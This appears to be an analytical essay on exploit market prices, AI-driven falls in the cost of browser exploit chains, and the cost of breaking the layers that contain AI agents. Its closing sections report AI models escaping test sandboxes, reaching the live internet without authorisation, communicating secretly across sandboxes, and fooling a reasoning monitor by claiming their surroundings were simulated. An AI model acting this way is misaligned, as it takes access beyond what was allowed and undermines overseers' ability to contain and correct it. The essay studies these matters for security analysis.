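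The difference matters for Schechter's rising reward, which works only if finders fear that a rival will claim it first. A finder with a 5.7 per cent chance of losing the reward over a year gains by waiting if the reward is expected to grow by more than about 6 per cent in that time. If the chance is 21 per cent, the reward would have to grow by more than about 27 per cent. When rediscovery is rare, finders can hold out for a higher price, and may sell a flaw for much more than it cost to find.

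These rates may not apply directly to a modern browser. All the data came from one group, which withheld some exploits that were too sensitive to share. The data end in March 2016, before many of the defences in current browsers and phones were introduced. They also compare private finds with public ones, and two governments' suppliers looking for the same kind of flaw might find the same one more or less often than these rates suggest.

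A low rate of rediscovery also has two opposite explanations. Flaws may be so hard to find that few people succeed, in which case each fix removes one of the attackers' few options. Or flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case a single fix barely helps. If flaws are plentiful and exploits are still expensive, the price mostly reflects a shortage of people who can turn flaws into exploits.

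### Do higher rewards bring out more flaws?

Skilled exploit developers seem to be scarce. Ablon and Bogart list the output of 21 researchers in the group they studied, and the three most productive account for 92 of 204 exploits, or 45 per cent. A buyer who doubles the price cannot quickly double the number of skilled developers. In the short run, much of the extra money may go to the same few people for work they would have done anyway.

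Economists measure this response with the elasticity of supply, roughly the percentage change in the quantity supplied for each 1 per cent change in price. If a company doubled its bounty, it would receive twice as many reports with an elasticity of 1, but only about 15 per cent more with an elasticity of 0.2. If researchers respond that weakly, a bounty that goes unclaimed after an increase is poor evidence that the flaws have run out, because the increase may have led few people to start looking.

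HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the zero-day market that the company developed with researchers from MIT and Harvard. They concluded that price alone does not control the market. Bounties helped to find flaws faster, especially in less mature software, but rewarding people for tools and techniques that help find flaws was a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stockpiles. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, so it has little reason to play down bounties. But the result comes from a simulation and depends on how its builders assumed researchers would behave.

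Ozment expected money to matter most at the start, when a large first reward could persuade people to learn a product. After that, they could look for further flaws with less effort. Public credit could also attract testers, since many already reported flaws for free. On this view, how much effort a bounty attracts depends on how well researchers know the product and how much prestige they gain by breaking it. An unclaimed $100,000 reward is therefore weaker evidence of security for an obscure new product than for Chrome.

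### Ranking, trend and level

Prices are most reliable for ranking attacks on the same product, using one buyer's price list. For example, Zerodium offered more for a Chrome exploit with a sandbox escape than for one without. The more expensive attack included everything in the cheaper one plus another step, so it was probably harder. Prices are much less reliable for ranking different products, as the comparison of Tor Browser with Firefox shows.

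Prices are moderately good evidence of whether a product is becoming more or less secure if several kinds of buyer move their prices in the same direction over many years. Since the mid-2010s, brokers' prices and makers' bounties for phone and browser attacks have both risen and the products' defences have improved, so phones and browsers have probably become harder to attack. Prices are weaker evidence of how fast this has happened, because growing demand could account for much of the increase in price. A change by one buyer in one year, like Zerodium's in 2019, is weak evidence even of whether security is improving.

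Prices are least useful for estimating a system's absolute level of security. A documented sale can set an upper limit on the cost of breaking a product, but such sales are rare. Public rewards seldom meet the conditions for setting a lower limit. For example, Apple's basic reward for a zero-click iPhone attack is $5 million below Crowdfense's advertised price, so a researcher who has such an attack may have a financial reason not to report it to Apple.

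## Has AI broken the link between past prices and future costs?

AI has made some browser exploits so much cheaper to produce that past prices are now a poor guide to future costs. In August 2026 a researcher at the security firm XBOW directed AI agents for six days, spent about $40,000 on AI and produced a full exploit chain against Chrome. Google paid $250,000 for it. The broker Crowdfense advertises up to $1.5 million for a chain against desktop Chrome. Whether exploits stay this cheap to produce depends mostly on how fast defenders use the same tools to remove flaws and how many new flaws developers add.

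### A Chrome chain in six days

XBOW has an interest in the story because it sells automated security testing, as shown in 蕃新聞's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese version of the company's press release. Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws in the chain, but the reported cost and time rest on XBOW's word.

Dolan-Gavitt (2026), who built the chain, estimates in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that a full Chrome chain would once have taken a team of four about six to nine months. At Ablon and Bogart's assumed labour cost of $210,000 a year per developer, that work would have cost $420,000 to $630,000. Six days of one researcher's time plus the AI charges come to about $45,000, roughly a tenth as much.

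The six days exclude a lot of preparation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW took on the challenge in January and needed two months to build its first full chain. If four people worked on that chain full time, their labour alone cost $140,000, and the two chains averaged more than $90,000 each. A firm starting from nothing would have to pay to learn the same things.

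It would also need people who know browsers. XBOW's agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit, while the researchers chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can pay to use. When OpenAI tested the same model on Chromium and Firefox without human guidance, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a working full chain. The cost of breaking Chrome has therefore fallen more for experts than for amateurs.

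Not every expert team has been as fast. Calif, the team that broke Apple's new memory protection on a Mac, also built a Chrome exploit chain in 2026. According to Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the chain combined five flaws and took three months of part-time work. The team used AI models from three companies for most of that work and collected $117,000 in rewards from Google.

Published successes also make the work look cheaper than it is, because a firm that spends $40,000 and finds nothing has little reason to announce it. If only one such effort in four succeeds, each working chain costs about $180,000, which is still less than Google's reward.

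### The falling cost of finding one flaw

Xint, another seller of automated security testing, tested seven publicly available AI models on the much smaller task of finding one critical Chrome flaw that was not in their training data. In the first round, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A model found the flaw for $43 in July 2026, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24, according to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*.

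Xint dates the failed attempt to May in one place and to eight months before the September result in another, so the speed of the improvement is unclear. The cost fell tenfold between July and September. At that rate it would fall a millionfold in a year, so it is unwise to extrapolate from one flaw.

Xint also knew the flaw was there. Pesoli and colleagues argue that finding a known flaw again is a useful check on a tool but weak evidence of the cost of real discovery, in which nobody knows where to look or whether there is anything to find. They give an example from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, an AI model that the company announced in 2026. The run that found a much-publicised flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but nobody could have bought that run alone. It was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen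 other findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost roughly $400 to $800.

Newer models do not always make successful attacks cheaper. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's success rates against current, widely used systems remained low, and that each success cost about the same as with the previous model, GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

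The most extreme comparison comes from outside browsers. A researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over websites that run WordPress. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* puts the cost at about $25. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) compares that with a broker's price of $500,000, which is 20,000 times as high. The attack did not have to escape a browser sandbox, so it is a poor match for a Chrome chain. But the comparison shows how far a list price can exceed production cost when a new tool arrives and the broker has not revised its list.

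| Target | Date (2026) | AI charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Chrome flaw | May or earlier | $350 | Not found |
| The same flaw | July | $43 | Found |
| The same flaw | September | $4.24 | Found |
| WordPress | July | About $25 | Working exploit |
| Current Chrome | August | About $40,000 | Full chain of three exploits |

### Why a cheap flaw is not a cheap exploit

Pesoli and colleagues split the work into stages and charge the cost of every failure to the results that survive. Their formula for the average cost of a flaw that someone has shown to be exploitable is:

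*C* = (*G* + *V* + *I*) / (*N* × *s* × *e*)

*G* is the total cost of generating candidate flaws, *V* is the cost of checking them, and *I* is the cost of working out which ones an attacker could use. *N* is the number of candidates, *s* is the share that are genuine vulnerabilities, and *e* is the share of those that are exploitable.

A public figure for *s* comes from Anthropic's two-week search of Firefox with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them (about 20 per cent) as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 in expert time, so checking can cost as much as the search.

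The table below works through an example in which every input is invented except *s*, which is 20 per cent. A team generates 200 candidates at $50 each. Experts, who cost $150 an hour, spend one hour on each candidate and then ten hours on each genuine flaw. One genuine flaw in ten is exploitable. The formula doesn't include the cost of a chain, so the last row adds it. A chain takes three exploitable flaws and three months of one engineer's time at $17,500 a month.

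| Stage | Cost of the stage | What survives | Average cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate candidates | $10,000 | 200 candidates | $50 |
| Check them | $30,000 | 40 genuine flaws | $1,000 |
| Test whether they are exploitable | $60,000 | 4 exploitable flaws | $25,000 |
| Join three into a reliable chain | $52,500 | 1 chain | $127,500 |

The example generously assumes that three of the four exploitable flaws happen to cross different barriers. If all four broke into the renderer, they would not make a chain.

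If AI generated the candidates for free, an exploitable flaw would still cost $22,500 and the chain would cost $120,000, only 6 per cent less than before. If candidates still cost $50 each but AI cut the cost of checking, testing and joining by 90 per cent, the chain would cost $19,500, a saving of 85 per cent. A result like Xint's, which concerns only the first stage, is therefore weak evidence about the price of a chain. XBOW's result is better evidence because its agents also did much of the later work.

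Progress on those later stages has been quick. In the Firefox project, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn flaws into exploits. This produced two crude exploits that worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. A researcher at the security firm Hacktron then used Claude Opus to build a working chain against an outdated copy of Chromium inside the chat program Discord. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that this took about $2,283 and 20 hours of human guidance. A few months later, XBOW's chain worked against a current version.

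Comparing $45,000 with $1.5 million exaggerates the profit that a seller could make. XBOW had to satisfy Google's reward rules once, whereas a government's supplier also has to maintain its chain, and no public test has measured how much AI saves on maintenance. Pesoli and colleagues expect raw candidates to get cheaper while production-grade chains remain a separate, expensive product.

### Defenders with the same tools

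Software makers have reported finding far more flaws with AI than anyone has reported finding for use in attacks. Mozilla credited the AI model Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the security flaws fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. Pesoli and colleagues note that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security flaws from all sources in April 2026.

Chrome's totals rose even more sharply. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The average rose from fewer than 47 per version to 536. Earlier in the year, Google's AI tools found a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. The research group Epoch AI found a similar jump across the industry. Disclosures of serious flaws reached about 2,500 in July 2026, about five times the highest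 figure before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Outside researchers were using AI too. By March, Google had received more Chrome bug reports than in all of 2025. In April, it set the base reward for a memory-safety flaw (an error in how a program handles memory) at $500, and SecurityWeek reported researchers' complaints that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. Google also phased out bonuses it had introduced a year earlier for certain kinds of exploit, after a surge in AI-driven submissions. The top reward for a full chain stayed at $250,000, and Google expected total spending on rewards to rise.

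Kovacs reports that Google quadrupled the base reward in October. If the base was still $500, it rose to $2,000, the same as in 2012 without adjusting for inflation. The partial reversal suggests that the spring cuts went too far for the more complex flaws, which Google said it wanted researchers to report. Google has also temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through a separate reward programme for open-source software, according to SecurityWeek.

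These changes widened the gap between the price of a flaw and the price of a finished attack. In 2012 Google paid $60,000 for a full compromise of Chrome, 30 times its base reward. In April 2026 the top reward was 500 times the base for memory-safety flaws, and after the October increase it was probably 125 times. The categories do not match exactly, but a wider gap is what we would expect under the staged model if AI had made the first stage easy and left the last one difficult.

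The April cuts reflect both how easy Chrome flaws had become to find and how useful outside reports still were to Google. Google said it wanted reports that add to what its own tools find. A report of a flaw it would have found anyway is worth little to it, however much work the report took. In Pesoli and colleagues' price formula, the term for usefulness to the buyer fell along with the cost of supply.

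Google paid only $1,000 in September for a report of a flaw that attackers were already using to run code inside Chrome's sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*). In its 2024 price list, Crowdfense offered up to $200,000 for a working exploit that does the same.

### Shorter lives for exploits

The best public account of how the exploit trade sees these changes is *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), from the security firm Margin Research. d'Antoine argues that a zero-day in heavily examined software is now only a "half-day", because so many AI models are searching the same code that a buyer must assume the exploit will not last long.

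Half-days are riskier for everyone in the trade. A supplier's customer may already have several exploits for the same target, or a rival may have the same exploit. Some customers may stop buying because they think they can produce exploits themselves. A supplier that searches with another company's AI model also risks that company, or anyone else, learning of the flaw. D'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between oversupply and undersupply.

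XBOW met one of these risks during its own project. Google already knew about a flaw that XBOW had built into one version of the chain, and XBOW kept the chain working only because it had prepared replacements. Including the three flaws in the final chain, XBOW relied on at least four, and at least one of them was already known. The sample is tiny, but for comparison, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found about 6 per cent of a private group's stockpile in a typical year.

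A shorter life can cancel out a lower production cost. Take a chain that used to cost $525,000, the middle of the range implied by Dolan-Gavitt's estimate, and suppose that it lasted a year. A chain that costs $45,000 makes continuous access cheaper only if it lasts longer than about a month:

*L* = 12 months × ($45,000 / $525,000) ≈ 1 month

If a chain costs $45,000 and lasts two weeks, a year of access takes 26 chains and costs $1.17 million, more than twice as much as before. But an attacker who needs to get in only once pays $45,000 instead of $525,000.

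Those two buyers could push prices in opposite directions. An intelligence agency that wants to read someone's messages for years would pay less for each exploit and might prefer a subscription. A thief who wants one file benefits from the whole fall in cost. List prices mostly reflect buyers like the agency, so they may not show a change that matters a great deal to the thief's victims.

D'Antoine gives no prices. Crowdfense's list had not changed when Trend Micro checked it in early 2026, but that was before the surge in AI-found flaws. Since then, no established broker has published a price list that would show how the trade has responded.

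### Will the flaws run out?

The cost of finding flaws could plausibly rise or stay low. It will rise if a browser contains a limited number of flaws and developers add few new ones, because mass discovery will leave fewer to find. It will stay low if flaws are very numerous, or if new code adds them as fast as defenders remove them.

A simple model helps to separate the two. Suppose each team that searches the code finds a share *a* of the remaining flaws per year. There are *D* defending teams, which fix everything they find, and developers add *b* new flaws a year. The number of flaws *N* settles where additions equal removals:

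*b* = *a* × *D* × *N*

An attacking team with the same tools finds *a* × *N* flaws a year, which equals *b* / *D* and so does not depend on the share *a*. In the long run, better search tools do not make flaws cheaper for attackers to find, provided that defenders have the same tools and keep using them as much. The cost then depends on how hard defenders search and how many flaws developers add.

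To show how the transition differs, the table assumes 20 defending teams and 100 new flaws a year. Each team at first finds flaws at an annual rate of 1 per cent of those remaining, and AI raises that rate to 10 per cent.

| Situation | Flaws in the code | Flaws one attacking team finds, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | 5 |
| AI arrives | 500 | 50 |
| One year later | About 110 | About 11 |
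| Long run | 50 | 5 |
| Long run, if new flaws triple | 150 | 15 |

Attackers get the full benefit of the new tools immediately, while defenders first have to fix the flaws that have already built up. On these numbers, the attackers' advantage mostly disappears within two years, unless faster coding also introduces more flaws.

The model favors defenders by treating all flaws as equally easy to find, assuming that fixes reach users immediately, and covering only the search for flaws. If AI also makes it cheaper to turn flaws into exploits, as XBOW's work suggests, depleting the supply of flaws does not reverse that saving.

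Two older studies looked for signs that software flaws were running out, at a time when people did nearly all the searching. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined public vulnerability records for several operating systems and found no clear evidence of this. Rescorla argued that if flaws were not running out, publishing them might do more harm than good, because attackers can use each disclosure against people who haven't installed the fix.

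*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. It found some depletion, as people reported flaws in the original code less and less often. The decline was slow. Half of the flaws in the original code survived for at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point, and flaws in that code still made up 62 per cent of all flaws reported during the study. OpenBSD's developers put unusual weight on security and left most of the old code alone, so depletion should have been easier to see there than in a browser that changes every few weeks.

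The two findings are compatible because flaws in a fixed body of code can run out slowly while new code keeps the total high, and Rescorla's records may have been too noisy to show a slow decline. Neither study could test what happens when the search for flaws speeds up more than tenfold within a few months.

Chrome's 1,072 fixes fit both forecasts. Google may have removed a large part of a limited stock of bugs, or the stock may be far larger than anyone thought. If Google kept searching just as hard, a steep fall in the number of fixes in later versions would suggest that the bugs were running out.

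Early signs suggest that many flaws remain. XBOW started work three days after Google published its total on 30 July 2026, and within a week it had found three more flaws that crossed Chrome's barriers. Attackers also kept finding flaws they could use. The one Google patched on 3 September was the sixth Chrome zero-day of the year found in attacks, whereas Google counted fewer than nine across all browsers in the whole of 2025. But flaws have been cleared out for only a few months, and in the model, attackers would still be finding them faster at this stage than before AI, even if the stock were on course to be depleted.

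Google is also trying to reduce the number of new flaws. Its AI tools check each change to Chrome's code, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Google is also replacing some of the most error-prone parts with code in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. But most of Chrome's own code is still in C++, an older language, and Chrome ships with about 1,700 components from other projects. Pesoli and colleagues point out that many open-source projects depend on unpaid maintainers, who don't have more time to work when they receive more reports. For that software, *D* in the model may be close to zero, however capable the tools are.

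### The speed of patching

A security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and AI shortens the time users have to install the fix before attackers can exploit that flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reports a test on 41 known flaws in one component of Chrome. Mythos, with occasional human hints, reached the highest level of exploitation on 21 of them, while GPT-5.5 reached it on two. The test covered only the first step of an exploit chain and did not include a sandbox escape. In the WordPress case, Searchlight Cyber withheld its details over a weekend so that website owners could update, but two other firms worked out the full attack before the weekend ended.

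Google has responded by speeding up its releases. It is moving to a major version every two weeks and testing two security updates a week, and it says that checking, fixing, testing and releasing now take one to two days. Users can delay a fix considerably longer, because an update takes effect only when Chrome restarts, so Google is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

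Recent fixes took longer than one to two days. The flaw that attackers were using in September had been reported on 4 August, 30 days before the patch. XBOW finished its chain on 7 August, and the two fixes with public dates arrived 18 and 27 days later. At XBOW's pace, an attacker could have built three or four more chains in 27 days.

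## What contains AI agents today, and what does breaking it cost?

Developers contain AI agents mostly with technology that already protected phones, browsers and cloud servers, so exploits against some parts of agent containment have public prices. The highest reward for breaking one of these parts is $250,000, as much as Google pays for a full exploit chain against Chrome. But in most of the containment failures that AI companies described in 2026, the agent did not need such a valuable exploit, because people had left internet access open by mistake or granted it on purpose.

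### Five kinds of barrier

The lightest barrier is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The prompt is meant to stop harmful actions that the agent is able to carry out, such as deleting files, so it works only if the user reads and understands it. Some products let a second AI model make some of these decisions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers, models trained to recognise dangerous actions, block them without asking the user.

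An operating-system sandbox, like the one around Chrome's renderer, limits which files a program can read or change and whether it can use the network. A coding agent's sandbox is meant to confine the damage from a bad command to the project the agent is working on. The kernel enforces these limits, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can remove them.

A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Containers start quickly and keep programs from interfering with one another. They protect less well against hostile code, because a single kernel flaw can open all of them. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on an ordinary container as a strong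 security boundary and recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, before it can reach the host (the real machine underneath). MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start fast enough for every agent to have its own. Firecracker, a widely used kind, relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel.

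An agent that never leaves its virtual machine can still do harm over the internet, such as by sending out private data. Network limits are meant to prevent this by allowing connections only to approved addresses. The cloud company Vercel (2026) enforces them on the host, where code inside the virtual machine cannot switch them off. Its firewall can also add login details to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without holding those details itself.

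Vercel runs each agent sandbox as a container inside a microVM, behind a firewall. It designs the sandbox assuming that hostile code already controls both the container and the microVM's kernel, and it treats the container as a convenience for developers.

Agents that run on a developer's own computer tend to have lighter protection. By late 2025, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code could both run commands in an operating-system sandbox and ask the user before acting outside it. Marchand and colleagues note that many open-source agents use ordinary containers, while large providers typically use microVMs or similarly strong isolation. OpenAI runs its models' actions on isolated virtual computers in the cloud during some training and testing, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

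Browsing agents differ in whose browser they use. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, browsed on a virtual computer in the company's cloud. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, released as a test version the next month, worked in the user's own browser, where the user was already logged in to email and other accounts. Chrome's sandbox, which confines web pages, does not restrict what an agent clicks and types on the user's behalf. The main limits on such an agent are permission prompts and restrictions on which sites it may visit.

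### Rewards for breaking each layer

The table lists the largest public rewards for parts of agent containment, with the reward for a Chrome chain for comparison.

| Barrier | Who pays | Highest reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Google (kernelCTF) | $71,337 | Reliable exploit of a new flaw on the main kernel version |
| KVM | Google (kvmCTF) | $250,000 | Full escape with a zero-day |
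| KVM | Pwn2Own 2026 | $50,000 | Escape to the host |
| Firecracker | Pwn2Own 2026 | $100,000 | Escape to the host |
| VMware ESXi | Pwn2Own 2026 | $150,000 | Escape to the host |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | Pwn2Own 2026 | $250,000 | Escape to the host |
| Vercel's agent sandbox | Vercel, August 2026 | $50,000 | Access to another customer's data |
| Google's cloud | Google, November 2026 | $250,000 | Full administrative control |
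| Chrome | Google, 2026 | $250,000 | Full chain |

Google's kernelCTF programme pays for exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. Its rules date from when version 6.1 was the current long-term kernel, so the amounts may have changed. Under those rules, a working exploit earns $21,337, plus $10,000 if it succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, $20,000 if it works without a certain optional kernel feature, and $20,000 if the flaw is a zero-day, up to a total of $71,337. A single submission can also win on other versions of the kernel, and Google (2023) put the overall maximum at $133,337.

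These rewards can serve as a rough price for escaping an ordinary container. In an earlier programme, Google invited researchers to break into its container service by any route. Every successful entry up to 2022 used a kernel flaw, according to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*.

Under the kernelCTF rules, an exploit that uses a flaw with a published fix but meets every other condition still earns $51,337, only $20,000 less than a zero-day. A government that wants to break into up-to-date machines would have little use for one. Google pays for these exploits because it wants to learn how they work and design mitigations against them.

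AI can now produce some kernel exploits for far less than these rewards. Kovacs reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 kernel flaws for about $1,280 each. That is less than 2 per cent of the $71,337 reward, although some of the flaws may be unreachable from inside a tightly restricted container. Nobody could sell all 948 to Google at the full reward, because Google pays only the first successful entrant on each release of the main kernel version. A new release arrives every two to four weeks, which allows at most about 13 to 26 winners a year. The reward therefore cannot serve as one of Schechter's floors on the cost to break.

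For virtual machines, Google launched kvmCTF, which pays up to $250,000, three and a half times the kernel figure. SecurityWeek reports that the programme accepts only zero-days and pays between $10,000 and $100,000 for flaws that fall short of a full escape. Google set both scales, so the gap probably means it considers a virtual machine escape harder, more damaging or both.

Other buyers offer very different amounts for escapes from the same software. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists a $50,000 prize for an escape from KVM, a fifth of Google's reward. The prize for Firecracker, which runs on KVM, was twice as high because Amazon's cloud division co-sponsored the contest and helped pay for it. Pwn2Own's $250,000 prize for Hyper-V equals the maximum Microsoft set for its own Hyper-V bounty in 2017. The sponsors' budgets could explain the whole fivefold difference between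 the KVM and Hyper-V prizes, so the prizes don't show that KVM is easier to escape from.

The contest as a whole paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days in May 2026, or about $27,600 each. According to Childs, it had paid $1,078,750 for 28 the year before, or about $38,500 each. If AI had made flaws easier to find, we would expect the average payment to fall and the number of zero-days to rise, but the organisers also changed the categories.

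Pwn2Own now offers prizes for attacks on AI agents. In its new category for coding agents, contestants must exploit a flaw in the agent through material they control, such as a web page or code repository, while the agent does an ordinary task. Attacks that depend on the user turning off permission prompts do not count. Contestants who attacked a Microsoft Office program could earn an extra $50,000 by also making Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, leak data or take an action. These prizes are for outsiders who hijack an agent and don't cover an agent that leaves its sandbox unprompted.

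Most AI companies' bounties are too broad to show what breaking a single barrier costs. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports that a contest for flaws in Copilot and Microsoft's cloud offered up to $4 million and paid more than $1.6 million for over 600 submissions. That is about $2,700 per submission, counting any that earned nothing. Microsoft (2025) raised the total on offer to $5 million for the next contest. OpenAI raised the maximum in its general security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for ways to make its models ignore their safety rules, a different problem from escaping a sandbox. Arghire's *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (2026) describes a $250,000 reward for design flaws that give full administrative control in Google's cloud, whether or not an agent is involved.

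### A direct price for an agent sandbox

Vercel's bounty comes closest to a price for agent containment itself. For two weeks in August 2026, the company offered up to $50,000 per report, from a pool of $1 million, for breaking the microVM or the network limits. It paid nothing for container escapes that stayed inside the microVM. Before the programme, Vercel's chief technology officer had tested the sandbox with an openly available model without safeguards, and the model did not escape.

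A human researcher did better, finding a zero-day in KVM through the programme. The flaw exposed the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes but gave control of the host only in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) relays a report that Vercel paid the full $50,000.

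If that report is right, Schechter's reasoning implies that breaking this layer cost at most $50,000 at the time. The payment is a fifth of what Google paid in 2025 for an escape from Chrome's sandbox, and equals what kvmCTF offered at its launch for a flaw that lets an attacker read the host's memory at will. The cost per victim could be much lower, because an attacker might have used the same flaw against other companies that run agents on KVM.

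Any money left in Vercel's pool is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. The programme's two weeks included only ten working days, and the exploit developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed needed an average of 21 to find a flaw, although AI has since shortened the search. In October, after the programme closed, researchers at the security startup AIR described a flaw in the sandbox's network limits that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations, as Smalley reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026).

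Some of the most common weaknesses have no market price. A wrong setting at one company is no use against another and disappears once someone corrects it, so a broker has nothing to resell. Nor can a broker resell one agent's excess access or one user's habit of approving every prompt. Even for virtual machines, broker prices cover only some products. Crowdfense's $500,000 price is for an escape from ESXi or Hyper-V, and Firecracker runs on neither.

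### The public record of failures

In the first well-known case, OpenAI's o1 model used a service exposed by a misconfiguration to read files outside its container during a hacking exercise. OpenAI disclosed the incident in 2024, and Marchand and colleagues recount it.

The cases from 2026 had more serious consequences. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into three organisations' systems during tests where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK government's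 AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it access. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI resumed training without live internet access, after agents had bypassed sandbox controls and exposed weaknesses in its isolation.

None of these accounts gives a price for the escape. OpenAI wrote only that its models used "a substantial amount of inference compute", meaning computing power to run them. Anthropic reports that each of its runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

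Slow detection makes an escape easier because it allows more attempts. OpenAI says a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see its significance. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July. OpenAI had also left out of its tests some of the safeguards it uses in public products, to measure what the models could do.

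Anthropic says the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Another of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that worried the company most because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

The main consequence of these failures for both companies was delayed work. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible, delayed training runs and introduced stricter controls that it said would slow its research. OpenAI's technical report lists measures including tighter network limits, more layers of confinement and regular automated tests of its defences.

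### Why a dollar per attempt is not the price of a zero-day

The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark in March 2026 with much lower figures. Marchand and colleagues found that leading models could often escape from containers with known weaknesses, and that many attempts cost about $1. They also found that a newer model later succeeded at every task at least once.

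The researchers planted the weaknesses themselves, and each task had a documented solution, so a model never searched a container that had no way out. The $1 therefore leaves out the cost of searches that find nothing, as do Xint's figures for a known Chrome flaw.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *w* the share of real containers that have the weakness, and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds when the weakness is there. The average cost of each container broken is:

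*C* = *c* / (*w* × *p*)

In a benchmark, every container has the weakness, so *w* is 1. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, each escape costs $2 on average. If only one real container in a hundred has the weakness, the average cost rises to $200, and the attacker cannot choose which containers are vulnerable. For a particular container that its owner has patched and configured properly, *w* is zero and no number of attempts will succeed. Buyers pay for a zero-day because it works on up-to-date machines, including their target.

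A real attacker also has reasons to avoid failed attempts, which can crash the container or alert the owner of a live system. Exploit buyers pay extra for reliability and secrecy. The benchmark required neither, and nobody was watching for intruders.

The $1 figure also depends on how many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) the researchers let a model process per attempt. The limit was 2.5 million in the first round and 100 million in the later tests of newer models, so an attempt that used all 100 million would have cost much more.

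Breaking out of a badly configured container may cost only a few dollars. The easiest tasks used the kinds of mistakes that also occur in developers' tools and hastily built agents. The $250,000 reward for a KVM escape does not reflect the security of such a container, because the agent can get out more cheaply through the misconfiguration.

### Wrong settings or unknown flaws?

At first sight, misconfiguration seems to have caused most of the incidents. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident with the same cause as its first three. With the OpenAI and UK cases from that summer, that makes six main incidents on the live internet. Four resulted from misconfiguration, one from deliberately granted access and one from an unknown flaw.

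However, those four incidents are not independent. They all happened in tests built by the same outside firm, so they may all result from one misunderstanding. Counting by cause gives three incidents instead of six, one of each kind. OpenAI's case also partly involves granted access, because the unknown flaw was in a service the company had allowed its models to use.

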